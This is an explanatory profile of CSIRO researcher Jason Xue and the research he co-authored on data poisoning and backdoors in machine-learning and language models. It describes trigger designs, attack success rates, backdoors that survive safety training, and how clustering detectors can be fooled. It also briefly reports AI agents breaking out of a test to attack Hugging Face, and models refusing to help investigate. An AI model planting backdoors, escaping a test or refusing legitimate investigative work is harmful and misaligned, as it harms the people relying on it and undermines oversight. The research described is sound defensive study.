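# Jason (Minhui) Xue at CSIRO's Data61 and his views on securing AI

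## Xue's position at Data61 and the problem his team works on

Jason (Minhui) Xue is a computer security researcher who leads the AI Security sub-team at Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO (the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation), Australia's national science agency. He studies how attackers can corrupt machine learning models and how defenders might detect it. Two kinds of attack recur in the experiments in his co-written papers. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

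Xue has made few public statements in his own name. Much of the evidence about his views comes from papers he co-authored, including a 2023 position paper, and from descriptions by CSIRO or his colleagues. Career records and staff pages show his job and what CSIRO wants from his team, rather than his own views.

### CSIRO and Data61

CSIRO works in fields from agriculture to radio astronomy. Its recruitment notice *Executive Director Technology, National Facilities and Collections* (2026) describes the agency's task as research that assists Australian industry, benefits the community and achieves national objectives. The government influences its direction. The responsible minister issues a Statement of Expectations, CSIRO replies with a Statement of Intent, and a Corporate Plan then covers four years of work, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, on the agency's funding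 and governance.

Data61 grew out of a funding cut to National ICT Australia (NICTA), a computing research centre dating from 2002. In May 2014 the Abbott government announced that it would stop funding NICTA after June 2016. CSIRO took NICTA over and merged it with its own Digital Productivity Flagship, and the two bodies confirmed the merger in August 2015. This history comes from the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026), a union article that also reprints a report by the news site InnovationAus.

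The usual figure for Data61's size is about 1,000 people, which includes people who are not employees. *Our Board*, a page from the Cyber Security CRC, a research centre in which CSIRO took part, counts staff and affiliates together. Surya Nepal, who heads CSIRO's Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group, also includes students. He wrote in *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Research at CSIRO* (2025) that the unit had more than 300 PhD students and more than 200 government and corporate partners.

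Data61 is no longer a separate unit, having merged with CSIRO's Manufacturing unit. In May 2025, the agency's leadership chart listed Jon Whittle as head of Data61 and Marcus Zipper as head of Manufacturing (CSIRO, 2025). Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit* reported that both men left on 14 November that year. CSIRO formally consulted staff about merging the two units in March 2026 and told them of the decision in April. In a May newsletter for its graduate students, CSIRO (2026) announced the combined unit as CSIRO Technology, "with the Data61 branding gradually transitioning over time".

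The merger followed two years of staff losses. The CSIRO Staff Association counts about 120 departures from Data61 since July 2024, mostly resignations (59) and fixed-term contracts that CSIRO did not renew (42). Of the lost posts, 28 were early-career research positions. The union was a party to the dispute, and a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm the total to InnovationAus, although the union says CSIRO had already admitted it the previous November. The breakdown does not link any departure to Xue's sub-team.

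By late 2026, the change was visible in most places where Data61's name had appeared. At the unit's old web address, CSIRO now describes a Technology Research Unit with Katja Digweed as director. Liming Zhu, a software engineer well known for work on responsible AI, is one of its research directors. ASPI, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls Zhu the "former Head of Data61" in a 2026 speaker biography. He most likely ran Data61 for some months between Whittle's departure and its merger into the larger unit, though the biography gives no dates.

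### Career and current title

On his website Xue lists a bachelor's degree in pure and applied mathematics (2013) and a doctorate in computer science (2018), both from East China Normal University. Keith W. Ross supervised the doctorate. Xue then moved to Australia, where from 2018 to 2019 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Macquarie University's cyber security hub and a visiting research scientist at Data61. He was a lecturer at the University of Adelaide from 2019 until 2022, when he joined Data61 as a senior research scientist and head of AI Security. He has since taken adjunct posts at Adelaide University's Responsible AI Research Centre (2024) and the University of Melbourne (2025).

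His exact title after the merger is less certain. The biography on Xue's site still places him at "CSIRO's Data61", as does CSIRO's *Our Staff*, the cybersecurity group's staff page, which lists him as "Senior Research Scientist, Supervisor". But the staff page looks out of date. It lists his colleague Kristen Moore as a senior research scientist at Data61, whereas Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), a collection of scientists' comments from July, describes her as a principal research scientist who leads a team "within the Technology Research Unit". Her case suggests that the cyber teams moved across with their leaders in place. CSIRO's *Expert commentary* (2026), an article of 26 November featuring another member of the group, also appears under Technology on the agency's website. In late 2026, Xue is probably a senior research scientist and lead of the AI Security sub-team, in what is now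 the Technology Research Unit, though his place in that unit is an inference from where his colleagues went.

Only a few of Xue's many awards bear on AI security. In 2025 a technical committee of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gave him a mid-career award whose citation covers systems security, privacy and "the responsible development of artificial intelligence". He also lists a runner-up prize for best paper at the 2021 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), a leading venue in the field. He does not name the paper, and until a conference record identifies it, we can't tell whether the prize was for his research on backdoors. He had at least one paper at that meeting on a quite different subject. *Snipuzz* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2021), which Xue co-authored, describes a tool that sends altered messages to internet-connected devices to find faults in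 their built-in software. Tests on 20 popular devices found five previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### The AI Security sub-team

AI Security is one of two main sub-teams in the Cyber Security Automation and Orchestration team, which Seyit Camtepe leads. The other, Automated Security, is led by Muhammad Ejaz Ahmed and uses machine learning to analyse malware and check open-source software for weaknesses. CSIRO's *Cyber Security Automation and Orchestration (CySA) Team* explains why one team needs both. Attackers take up new technology quickly, so defenders need automation too. Much of that automation now depends on AI, which has "critical vulnerabilities" of its own. If a company relies on a model to recognise malware, anyone who can tamper with the model can control what it lets through.

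CSIRO gives the sub-team three aims: to develop trustworthy algorithms, to "install guardrails for responsible design and deployment of AI systems", and to apply trustworthy AI to "real-world cyber-critical applications". The first concerns the model itself, while the second also covers the people and procedures around it. Some of Xue's listed grants appear to fall under the third aim. One project (2024–2027) concerns responsible AI in energy networks, and another (2024–2026) concerns the security of AI built into virtual and augmented reality equipment for health care.

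The same CSIRO page mentions connecting "the cyber domain and feature space". This seems to mean keeping track of both real programs or network messages and the numbers a model receives in their place. Those numbers stand for features, such as how often a program calls a certain function. An attack may work on the numbers but be useless because no working program could have them. A small, harmless-looking edit to a real program can also change the numbers a lot. Laboratory results carry over to real security systems only if researchers keep track of both.

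These aims come from a CSIRO page that names no author. Xue may well have drafted them, since he leads the sub-team, but they are better evidence of what his job covers than of what he believes.

Xue's remit is also modest in organisational terms. The staff page lists him as a "Supervisor", the group's usual title for the head of a sub-team. Ahmed has the same title, as does Seung Jang, who runs a sub-team on emerging technology in a neighbouring team. Nepal says the whole group has more than 60 scientists and more than 50 PhD students in four teams. That is about fifteen scientists per team, so a fair guess is seven or eight per sub-team, plus students. Judging by his record, Xue works much like a senior academic with a small laboratory. He publishes with his staff and students, brings in grants, and has a large say in which problems they take up.

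Xue's team leader is Camtepe, whose group leader is Nepal. Above Nepal, the reporting line probably runs through Zhu, whose responsibilities include cybersecurity, to Digweed, the unit's director. The unit falls within the portfolio of an executive director who reports to the Chief Executive. As director of Data61, Whittle led hundreds of people across robotics, data science and security, and had to manage a funding shortfall. Xue has no such authority, and he cannot set CSIRO's AI policy, which has to fit the agency's Corporate Plan and the minister's expectations. He does not necessarily share the positions CSIRO publishes on responsible AI, and what he says in a talk does not commit CSIRO.

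### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Nepal lists "poisoning and backdooring" among Data61's research topics in AI and cybersecurity, along with red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). CSIRO does not name poisoning or backdoors in its three aims. A small example with invented figures shows how the attack works.

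Suppose a newspaper wants to filter out abusive comments, so it trains a model on 10,000 comments, each with the label "abusive" or "acceptable". An attacker writes 100 abusive comments, puts the same rare letter from an old Cyrillic alphabet into each one, and gets them into the training set with the label "acceptable". They make up 1% of the data. During training, the model adjusts itself to predict the labels, and the rare letter perfectly predicts "acceptable", however vile the rest of the comment. Relying on the letter doesn't make the model less accurate on other comments, because the letter hardly ever occurs in them. So the model learns the ordinary signs of abuse, but also learns to ignore them when the letter is present.

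The newspaper tests the filter on 1,000 new comments, 500 of them abusive. Then someone who knows the secret adds the letter to each abusive comment and runs them through the filter again.

| Test | Ordinary filter | Backdoored filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on 1,000 clean comments | 950 | 950 |
| Abusive comments with the letter that get through, out of 500 | 25 | 490 |

The bottom row shows the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model gives the output the attacker chose. Here it is 490 out of 500, or 98%. The count excludes acceptable comments because the filter would have passed them anyway. The ordinary filter also misses 25 of 500 abusive comments, or 5%, so the damage from the backdoor is the increase from 5% to 98%.

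The newspaper sees the top row, which is identical for both filters. A test on clean data measures how a filter handles the kind of comments people normally write, and both filters handle those the same way. A bigger test hardly helps. If one comment in a million contains the letter by chance, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it even once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). If the letter did turn up in an abusive comment, it would add one wrong answer to roughly 500 ordinary mistakes, and nobody would have a reason to investigate it.

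The newspaper could find a single-character trigger by trying every character, though this would be tedious. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, has more than 150,000 of them, so adding each in turn to 500 abusive comments would take about 75 million runs of the filter. Trying every two-character trigger would take more than ten trillion runs, and real triggers can be whole phrases or, in an image, a small patch of any colour in any position. A defender who does not know what to look for has to find the fault some other way, for example by examining the training data or the inside of the model.

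Poisoning and backdoors often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the attacker had mislabelled every comment that insults one politician, the filter would learn to let those insults through without a trigger, and a clean test with enough such comments in it would expose the problem. A contractor who trains the model for the newspaper could plant a backdoor directly, without touching the newspaper's data.

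Newer systems give attackers more options. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, often looks things up in a memory or document store while it works. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes an attack called AgentPoison in which the attacker plants malicious records in that store without changing the model. The attacker tunes the trigger so that a request containing it makes the agent retrieve those records. This extends the term "poisoning" beyond training data, but the agent still works normally until a request contains the trigger.

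Removing a backdoor is also hard. The same survey cites 2024 experiments in which backdoors survived standard safety training, when developers later train a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. They persisted most in larger models and in models that had learned to write out their reasoning before answering. As with the newspaper's test, part of the explanation may be that if the trigger never comes up during safety training, that training does little to change how the model responds to it.

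## What Xue has said in talks, CSIRO material and a position paper

In June 2022, the year he joined Data61, Xue gave an online seminar for Monash University in Melbourne. There is no recording, at his request, so the main record is the university's announcement, *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* (2022). According to the abstract, Xue would survey his recent research, starting with ways to locate users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and Yik Yak, an app for anonymous messages between people in the same area. He would then discuss "search engine poisoning" under European privacy law. The last part would be about internet-connected devices and would include hidden backdoors in language models, the subject of a study he had co-authored.

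Most of the abstract is about privacy. It opens with the risk that publicly available data can lead to "deep intrusions into our lives". Its strongest claim is that the research puts "the most important privacy law of the decade into question", meaning the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Backdoors appear only at the end. Speakers usually write their own abstracts, so the wording is probably Xue's, even though it refers to him as "the speaker". The abstract is nearly all about attacks and includes nothing on how to prevent them. The best source for his views on defence is a paper he wrote the following year with seven co-authors.

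### Responsible AI for household energy

*RAI4IoE* (Xue, Nepal and colleagues, 2023) is a position paper that sets out a research plan for an "Internet of Energy", a network that would link solar panels, home batteries and electric cars so that their owners can sell power as well as buy it. It reports no experiments. Xue is the first author, in computer science usually the person who did most of the work. His co-authors come from CSIRO, Monash and the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States, and the views in the paper are those of all eight authors.

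Their argument starts with the electricity grid. Most household equipment is small by a power company's standards and belongs to many owners. They cite an Australian projection that more than 40% of energy customers will use such equipment by 2027, and more than 60% by 2050. Nobody could coordinate that many devices by hand, so AI models would have to forecast demand, help set prices, and decide when a parked car should charge and when it should feed power back to the grid.

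Those models need data from people's homes. Electricity readings can reveal when a household cooks, cleans and showers, and a car's charging record can reveal where its owner works. If most of the data comes from a wealthy suburb with many solar panels, the model may also work badly in suburbs with few. Because the network is open, an attacker will probably gain control of some devices, and could then manipulate prices, identify account holders or plant a backdoor.

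Xue and his co-authors treat privacy, fairness and security as parts of one problem, which they call responsible AI. By "responsible" they partly mean that everyone should have "efficient, secure, privacy preserving and safe access" to the energy market. In this sense, the operator owes security to each household, as well as using it to protect its own system.

They then divide the problem into three levels. At the data level, they want rules on whose data goes into the models and on what terms. Owners should be able to withdraw consent and have their records deleted, and a model may then have to unlearn what it learned from those records. Deleting names is not enough, because a household's pattern of energy use can identify it. At the model level, the aim is to train on data from many homes without exposing that data or letting attackers corrupt the result. At the software level, they want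 better tests, both before the system goes into use and while it is running.

### What they find wrong with current methods

The authors make three criticisms of current practice. One concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. They call it the key technology in AI privacy, but say that it does not protect a model against Trojan attacks. They support this with citations and don't explain it, though the definition shows why it should be true. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one household's records, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some deliberate randomness. Differential privacy requires that, for any set S of possible results,

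P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is. If ε is 0.5, one household can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. But the limit weakens quickly when households act together. Twenty hijacked homes can multiply the probability by up to e^10, or about 22,000. A backdoor that had one chance in 10,000 of appearing by accident could become almost certain without breaking the guarantee.

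So the criticism holds for an attacker with many devices but is too sweeping for an attacker with only one, since a factor of 1.65 is a real restriction. The paper also says that differential privacy does not withstand gradient leakage, in which someone reconstructs private data from the updates a device sends during training. This is more surprising, because the method is meant to limit leaks. Whether the claim is true depends on how much noise the designers add and where. If each device sends its exact update and the server adds the noise afterwards, anyone who controls the server can still read the original update.

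Their second complaint is that most defences work against only one kind of attack. A Trojan detector looks for updates that would push the model towards bad behaviour. It would miss someone reconstructing a family's daily routine from the family's updates, because that attacker doesn't need to send anything suspicious. The two kinds of defence can also interfere with each other. A privacy system that hides individual updates from the server also hides them from a detector running there. The authors don't discuss this conflict, although it is a serious one for a plan meant to provide both privacy and security.

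The third complaint is that developers mostly judge an AI model by its accuracy on test data. Xue and colleagues see three weaknesses in this. Good test data is scarce, so a high score on one set does not show that the model will do well elsewhere. When the model makes a mistake, developers can't trace the cause as easily as they could in ordinary software. There are also few established ways to test whether a model is fair.

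They add that a poisoned model can reach its target accuracy while failing badly for one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model forecasts demand for 10,000 homes, 300 of them in one remote town. It is right for 40% of the homes in the town and 96% of the others, so its overall accuracy is still 94.3%. The town's bad results might come from an attack or from a lack of local data, and the overall score would be the same in both cases. This is probably the paper's best argument for studying security and fairness together, because checking only overall accuracy can miss both problems.

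As a remedy, the authors propose to keep checking a model after its release, using feedback from users, because no test set can cover every future situation. They also want to measure how uncertain a model is about each answer. They point out that models often give wrong answers with high confidence, including on inputs that contain a trigger. A single model's stated confidence would therefore not help much, so they include measures that compare the answers of several models.

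### Honest households that look like attackers

The most detailed security argument in *RAI4IoE* is about federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model while keeping their own data. Each device sends a server an update, which is a long list of numbers describing how the device would adjust the model. The server combines the updates and sends back an improved model, and the cycle repeats. Because the server never sees the data behind an update, it has to judge each device by these numbers.

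Many defences do this by sorting the updates into groups. They assume poisoned updates resemble each other and differ from honest ones, so an attack appears as a small, separate group. Xue and colleagues give two reasons why this can fail.

The first is that honest people differ. The paper's examples are that city dwellers travel differently from country people, and tourists differently from locals. Suppose 1,000 homes have electric cars, and 950 owners charge overnight while 50 work night shifts and charge at midday. The night workers' updates may form a tight cluster of their own, as an attacker's would. If the server discards them, it stops no attack, and the model gets worse at serving people who work nights.

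The opposite mistake is just as possible. Suppose an attacker controls 10 of the 950 ordinary homes, and each trains on real charging data and adds only a small push towards the backdoor. Most of the numbers in their updates are the same as their neighbours', so the grouping method may put them with the honest majority. The paper's diagram of this case shows honest and poisoned updates mixed together, with the method finding no clean boundary between them.

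Another part of the plan would make the problem harder. Ordinary federated learning assumes that every device can run the full model, which shuts out households with cheap or old equipment. The plan would let those devices train smaller versions of the model. That is fairer, but it also brings in more kinds of household and update, and this variety makes the detector more prone to error. The paper does not discuss this trade-off.

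Their answer is a detector with three tiers: spatial signature analysis, temporal signature analysis and σ-density analysis. They describe the tiers only briefly, but going by the names, the spatial tier compares updates from different devices, the temporal tier follows them over successive rounds of training, and the density tier looks at how tightly they cluster. The temporal tier seems the most promising, because a night-shift worker's updates should change as the person's habits change, whereas an attacker has to keep pushing towards the same backdoor.

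The position paper is more specific about the statistics. Some earlier detectors relied on the assumption that honest and poisoned samples each follow a bell curve, with different averages but the same spread. The paper proposes replacing this approach with a test called regularised maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions without assuming anything about their shape. The test could distinguish a group of devices that all score 5 from a group in which half score 0 and half score 10, although both average 5.

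They would measure how far out a suspicious sample lies using the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. Extreme values distort it less than they distort the standard deviation, so an attacker can't use them to hide as easily. For example, take five suspicion scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 50. The 50 inflates the standard deviation so much that it lies only about two standard deviations from the mean, which is not very unusual. The median is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so by that measure the same score is 48 units out.

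Better statistics do not fully solve the night-shift problem, however, because a more sensitive test of difference will also pick out unusual honest households more reliably. To separate unusual from malicious, the paper relies on explainable AI, methods that show which features led a model to its answer. If the explanation for a prediction doesn't fit the prediction, that may be a sign of a trigger. The idea is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it or the three tiers. Xue had co-authored a backdoor detector, Beatrix, that was tested in experiments, but those results don't show whether this design works.

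### CSIRO's article and texts he signed with others

CSIRO published an article about the energy project by Madeleine Clarke in November 2023. Clarke (2023) quotes Surya Nepal, Ling Liu of Georgia Tech, and Aaron Quigley, then Data61's science director. Xue does not appear in it.

The article still helps show how much of *RAI4IoE* is distinctive to Xue. Clarke names Nepal and Liu as the project's leaders. Nepal describes Australia's present approach to solar panels and batteries as "install and pray", because operators have little control over them after installation. Liu says the project will protect the energy system through "AI privacy, AI security, and AI fairness". *RAI4IoE* covers the same three concerns, and Nepal and Liu are its second and third authors. Grouping security with privacy and fairness was therefore a decision shared across the project, and it may not have been Xue's idea.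 He has kept working on the subject, since his current grant on energy networks, from a joint CSIRO and US funding programme, is for the same project.

In 2024 and 2025 Xue helped to organise LAMPS, a workshop on the privacy and security of large AI systems at the ACM CCS conference. Xue and nine co-authors say in their summary, *LAMPS '25* (Lam, Liu and colleagues, 2025), that the workshop exists to study the risks these systems pose in critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks. They stress the balance between advancing AI and keeping that infrastructure secure. The text matches *LAMPS '24* (2024) word for word, although the title changed from "Privacy and Safety Analysis" to "Privacy and Security Analysis". Neither that change nor a standard workshop description is strong evidence of Xue's own views. The LAMPS call for papers also invited work on anonymising data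 and on AI systems designed around people, which fits the interests in *RAI4IoE*.

Xue was also one of three guest editors of a 2025 issue of the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy on generative AI. In the *Call For Papers*, the editors ask for research on using generative AI to improve security and on protecting it from attack. Their 19 suggested topics include poisoning, federated learning and fairness, along with jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and the safety of AI agents. Neither of the last two comes up in *RAI4IoE*. The list shows what the editors thought their readers should discuss, but Xue may not have a settled opinion on every topic in it.

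### Press coverage and his comments on COVIDSafe

On his homepage, Xue lists coverage of his work by *The New York Times*, *The Australian Financial Review*, *The Courier*, Yahoo, ScienceDaily and the press release service PR Newswire, but he doesn't name the stories. All except *The Courier* were already in the biography that Monash published in June 2022, so most of the coverage probably predates his work at Data61.

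The *New York Times* story was about the "right to be forgotten", which lets Europeans ask search engines to remove certain links about them. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Researchers Uncover a Flaw in Europe’s Tough Privacy Rules* reproduces the story's opening, and ScienceDaily's *Weak spots in Europe's 'Right to be Forgotten' data privacy law* (2016) covered the same research. Xue was a doctoral student when he did the study, *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016). He and his colleagues found that an outsider could often work out which links a search engine had removed, and who had asked for the removal. This may be the work behind the Monash abstract's remark about European privacy law. The study is not about attacks on AI models, but Xue returned to the right to be forgotten in *RAI4IoE*, as one reason a model might have to unlearn someone's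 data.

The Australian coverage was about COVID-19 contact tracing apps, which record who has been near whom so that health authorities can warn people after an infection. *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an automated tool that checks such apps for security and privacy faults. Xue and Seyit Camtepe, now his team leader, were co-authors. These apps were not AI systems either, but the episode produced some of the longest public statements in Xue's own words.

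In the University of Adelaide's 2020 press release *Australia's COVIDSafe app among safest in the world*, about a study of 34 apps, Xue said that the team had told all the developers about the faults on 23 May 2020, to give them time to fix their apps, and had later checked the apps again. Apps from Singapore, Vietnam and Spain no longer had their potential privacy leaks. A Malaysian app no longer had its trackers, which collect information about what people do on their phones. The makers of COVIDSafe, the Australian government's app, had encrypted the database it keeps on the phone. Xue suggested that the app should also detect "rooting", where someone bypasses the phone's built-in protections.

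The next day *The Australian Financial Review* ran a story with a headline calling COVIDSafe "best of class for privacy". Xue objected that the headline should have been about contact tracing apps being vulnerable, according to Sadler's InnovationAus report, *Mixed finding on COVIDSafe privacy*. A week later the minister responsible, Stuart Robert, claimed that the researchers had found COVIDSafe to be the most secure of the 34 apps. In fact they had judged it at risk from several kinds of attack. They rated it highly among apps that send data to a central server, but thought apps that keep the data on the phone were generally better for privacy.

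Xue told Sadler that COVIDSafe was "one of the safest in the world", but also that there is "no such thing as a 100 per cent secure and privacy-preserving system". He added that the team had "never studied the effectiveness of the app", so the study could not show whether it helped anyone to trace infections. Xue and his co-author Damith Ranasinghe also discussed the research on Sydney radio. 2SER's *COVIDSafe App found Among Safest in the World* introduces the interview but quotes neither of them.

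These comments give a fair idea of how Xue thinks about security in general. He wanted developers to hear about faults before the public did, he checked whether they had fixed them, and he resisted presenting a mixed result as a simple endorsement. *RAI4IoE* similarly criticises test accuracy because a good overall result can hide serious faults. But the comments are six years old and concern phone apps, so they don't show what he thinks about the risks from today's AI models.

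### What his colleagues have said

Xue's CV lists jobs, awards and grants but no talks or interviews. Some of his colleagues comment on AI in public much more readily. Kristen Moore, for example, gave a statement to Scimex in July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. She called the incident "the core alignment problem", in which a system pursues the goal it has been given in a way its makers never intended. She thinks safety instructions are not enough, and that developers should test powerful models in secure environments with close monitoring, restricted access and several layers of oversight. She also pointed out that some commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safety controls misclassified the evidence as an attack.

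Moore was discussing a system that did harm although no outsider had tampered with it. In *RAI4IoE* the danger comes from people who corrupt the model or steal its data, and the paper does not consider a model that causes trouble while pursuing its assigned goal. Moore served on the programme committee for LAMPS in 2025, and Xue may well agree with her, but her statement isn't evidence that he does.

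Ming Ding, a CSIRO group leader, made a more commercial case in an article from CSIRO (2025). He said building AI responsibly from the start reduces risk to users and creates trust, which has "real value in the market" and could give Australia a competitive advantage. Xue and his co-authors also mention the size of the energy market, but their main argument for responsible AI is that poorer households and communities need an equal chance to take part.

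## What the experiments on backdoored and poisoned models found

Xue has also co-authored experimental studies of attacks and defences, three of which deal directly with poisoning and backdoors. In a 2021 study he and his colleagues attacked language models, in a 2022 study they detected backdoors in image models, and in a 2024 study they altered data to protect its owner.

### Triggers that people overlook

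The weakness of the rare Cyrillic letter in the newspaper example is that a moderator who noticed it would wonder why it was there. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for triggers that nobody would notice. Xue, then at the University of Adelaide, was the fifth of seven authors, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

The researchers imagine an attacker who puts poisoned text on public websites and waits for a developer to collect it. The attacker doesn't know the model's design and controls less than 3% of the training data. The developer then fine-tunes an existing model on the mixture, training it further for a particular task. For the experiments, the researchers mixed the poison into standard research datasets and didn't tamper with any real websites.

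The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One swaps a few letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". A reader sees the same word, but a computer stores the two letters as different characters. The models in the study had a fixed vocabulary and replaced anything outside it with a marker meaning "unknown". The marker is rare in ordinary text, so the models easily learned to associate it with the output the attacker chose.

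The researchers acknowledge that a spell checker would catch the lookalikes. Their other trigger is a whole sentence, which a text generator writes as a continuation of the original text. Every poisoned text gets a different sentence, so there is no repeated phrase to search for, but the sentences share the generator's style. In one experiment, the backdoor was trained with triggers about subjects such as law and science, and it still worked when tested with triggers about the military and monsters. Varied sentences without a common style did much worse. When the researchers drew each trigger at random from a pool of 9,571 texts in the original dataset, the attack success rate was only 38%.

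They tested both triggers on three tasks. The sentence results below come from their more fluent generator, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-2.

| Task | Trigger | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting abusive comments | Lookalike letters | 0.3% (87 comments) | 98% |
| Detecting abusive comments | Generated sentence | 3% (876 comments) | 97% |
| Translating English to French | Lookalike letters | 0.05% (about 20,000 sentence pairs) | Nearly 100% |
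| Translating English to French | Generated sentence | About 0.5% (about 200,000 pairs) | Over 95% |
| Answering questions | Lookalike letters | 0.03% (27 questions) | 91% |
| Answering questions | Generated sentence | 0.5% (421 questions) | 91% |

The backdoored comment filter let abuse through. The translation model added a French sentence sending readers to a website for election information, and the question-answering model gave a planted answer. All three worked about as well as before on clean text.

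Some of the attacks were fragile. The translation model had learned to respond to lookalike letters at the start of a sentence. A three-letter trigger worked 99.8% of the time there, but only 5.7% of the time at the end of a sentence.

The evidence that people would miss the triggers is also weaker than the evidence that models respond to them. Li and colleagues judged the generated sentences mainly by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and did not ask human readers to spot the triggers. Some of their published examples repeat themselves or break off mid-sentence, which an alert moderator might well notice.

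In their proposed defence, the defender adds triggers to some test inputs and counts how often the model gives an unexpected output. This only works if the defender already knows which kind of trigger to try.

### What later work found about poisoning language models

The 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest. The comment filter and the question-answering model were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than those behind current chatbots. Many newer models can represent any character, so they don't need an "unknown" marker. They might still learn to react to an unusual character, but the 2021 paper's explanation wouldn't apply to them.

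Researchers have also questioned whether the share of training data that is poisoned is the right thing to measure. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from the AI company Anthropic and other organisations, describe this result in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a bigger training set gives little protection, because an attacker who needed 250 documents among a million would still need only about 250 among a billion.

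However, Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of models trained on human preferences, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data did not produce a backdoor that worked regardless of the request.

Their own experiments, from November 2026, had the stranger result that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned the other names they tried. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not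 have this effect.

They explain it with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German influence. Training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change to the model, which here is the task. An ordinary question doesn't involve number lists, so the model answers it in English. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

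Let L be the share of the German habit that the trained copy shows when a question mentions Michael. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and s runs from 0 to 1 according to how similar the two tasks are. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists a change tied to the task or to the name. Then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s × n_c)).

The authors set a at 50 and c at 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, s is 0 and L stays at 3%. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this doesn't confirm the theory, because the authors picked the constants themselves.

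The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction that explicitly asked it to cheat. When they gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, 6.7% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The figure was 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training data. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at about 4%.

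A buyer of training data might train a small test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. The researchers have shown this effect only in two small language models and a simple image classifier, using poison they made themselves. They did not test it in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so it is still unclear how far it applies to the biggest models.

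### Detecting a backdoor from inside the model

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked on defence. Xue was the fourth of the six authors, who were from Data61 and Swinburne University of Technology. They presented the work in 2023 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading security conference.

The Beatrix paper mainly deals with attacks that give each image its own trigger. Many earlier detectors assume that one trigger works on every image. STRIP, for example, lays other pictures over a suspicious image and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. This test fails if a trigger works only on the image it was made for. Surya Nepal and Derui Wang co-wrote the STRIP paper, and Wang is also the second author of the Beatrix paper, so Data61 researchers were partly finding limits in their own earlier work.

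Their imagined attacker can poison the training data freely. The defender can look inside the finished model and has a few images known to be clean, usually 30 for each class (a category the model sorts images into). To process an image, a model calculates many features, such as how strongly each part of the image resembles an edge or a texture. The model may give an image with a trigger the same final answer as a normal one but reach that answer through an unusual combination of features.

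A made-up example shows why combinations matter. Suppose a model has two features and measures both at two positions in each image.

| | Normal image | Image with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Feature pairs at the two positions | (0,0) and (2,2) | (0,2) and (2,0) |
| Average of each feature | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Average product of the two features | 2 | 0 |

Comparing only the features' averages can't distinguish these images, but comparing their average product can, because the features rise together in the normal image and move in opposite directions in the other. A Gram matrix is a table of such products for every pair of features. If a matrix v has a row for each feature and a column for each position, the Gram matrix is v multiplied by its own transpose, vvᵀ. Beatrix also calculates Gram matrices from higher powers of the features, which give more weight to strong responses.

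Beatrix calculates the normal range of each table entry from the clean images, using the median absolute deviation, which *RAI4IoE* later borrowed. It then adds up how far a new image falls outside those ranges. The defender sets the alarm level by deciding how many false alarms to accept.

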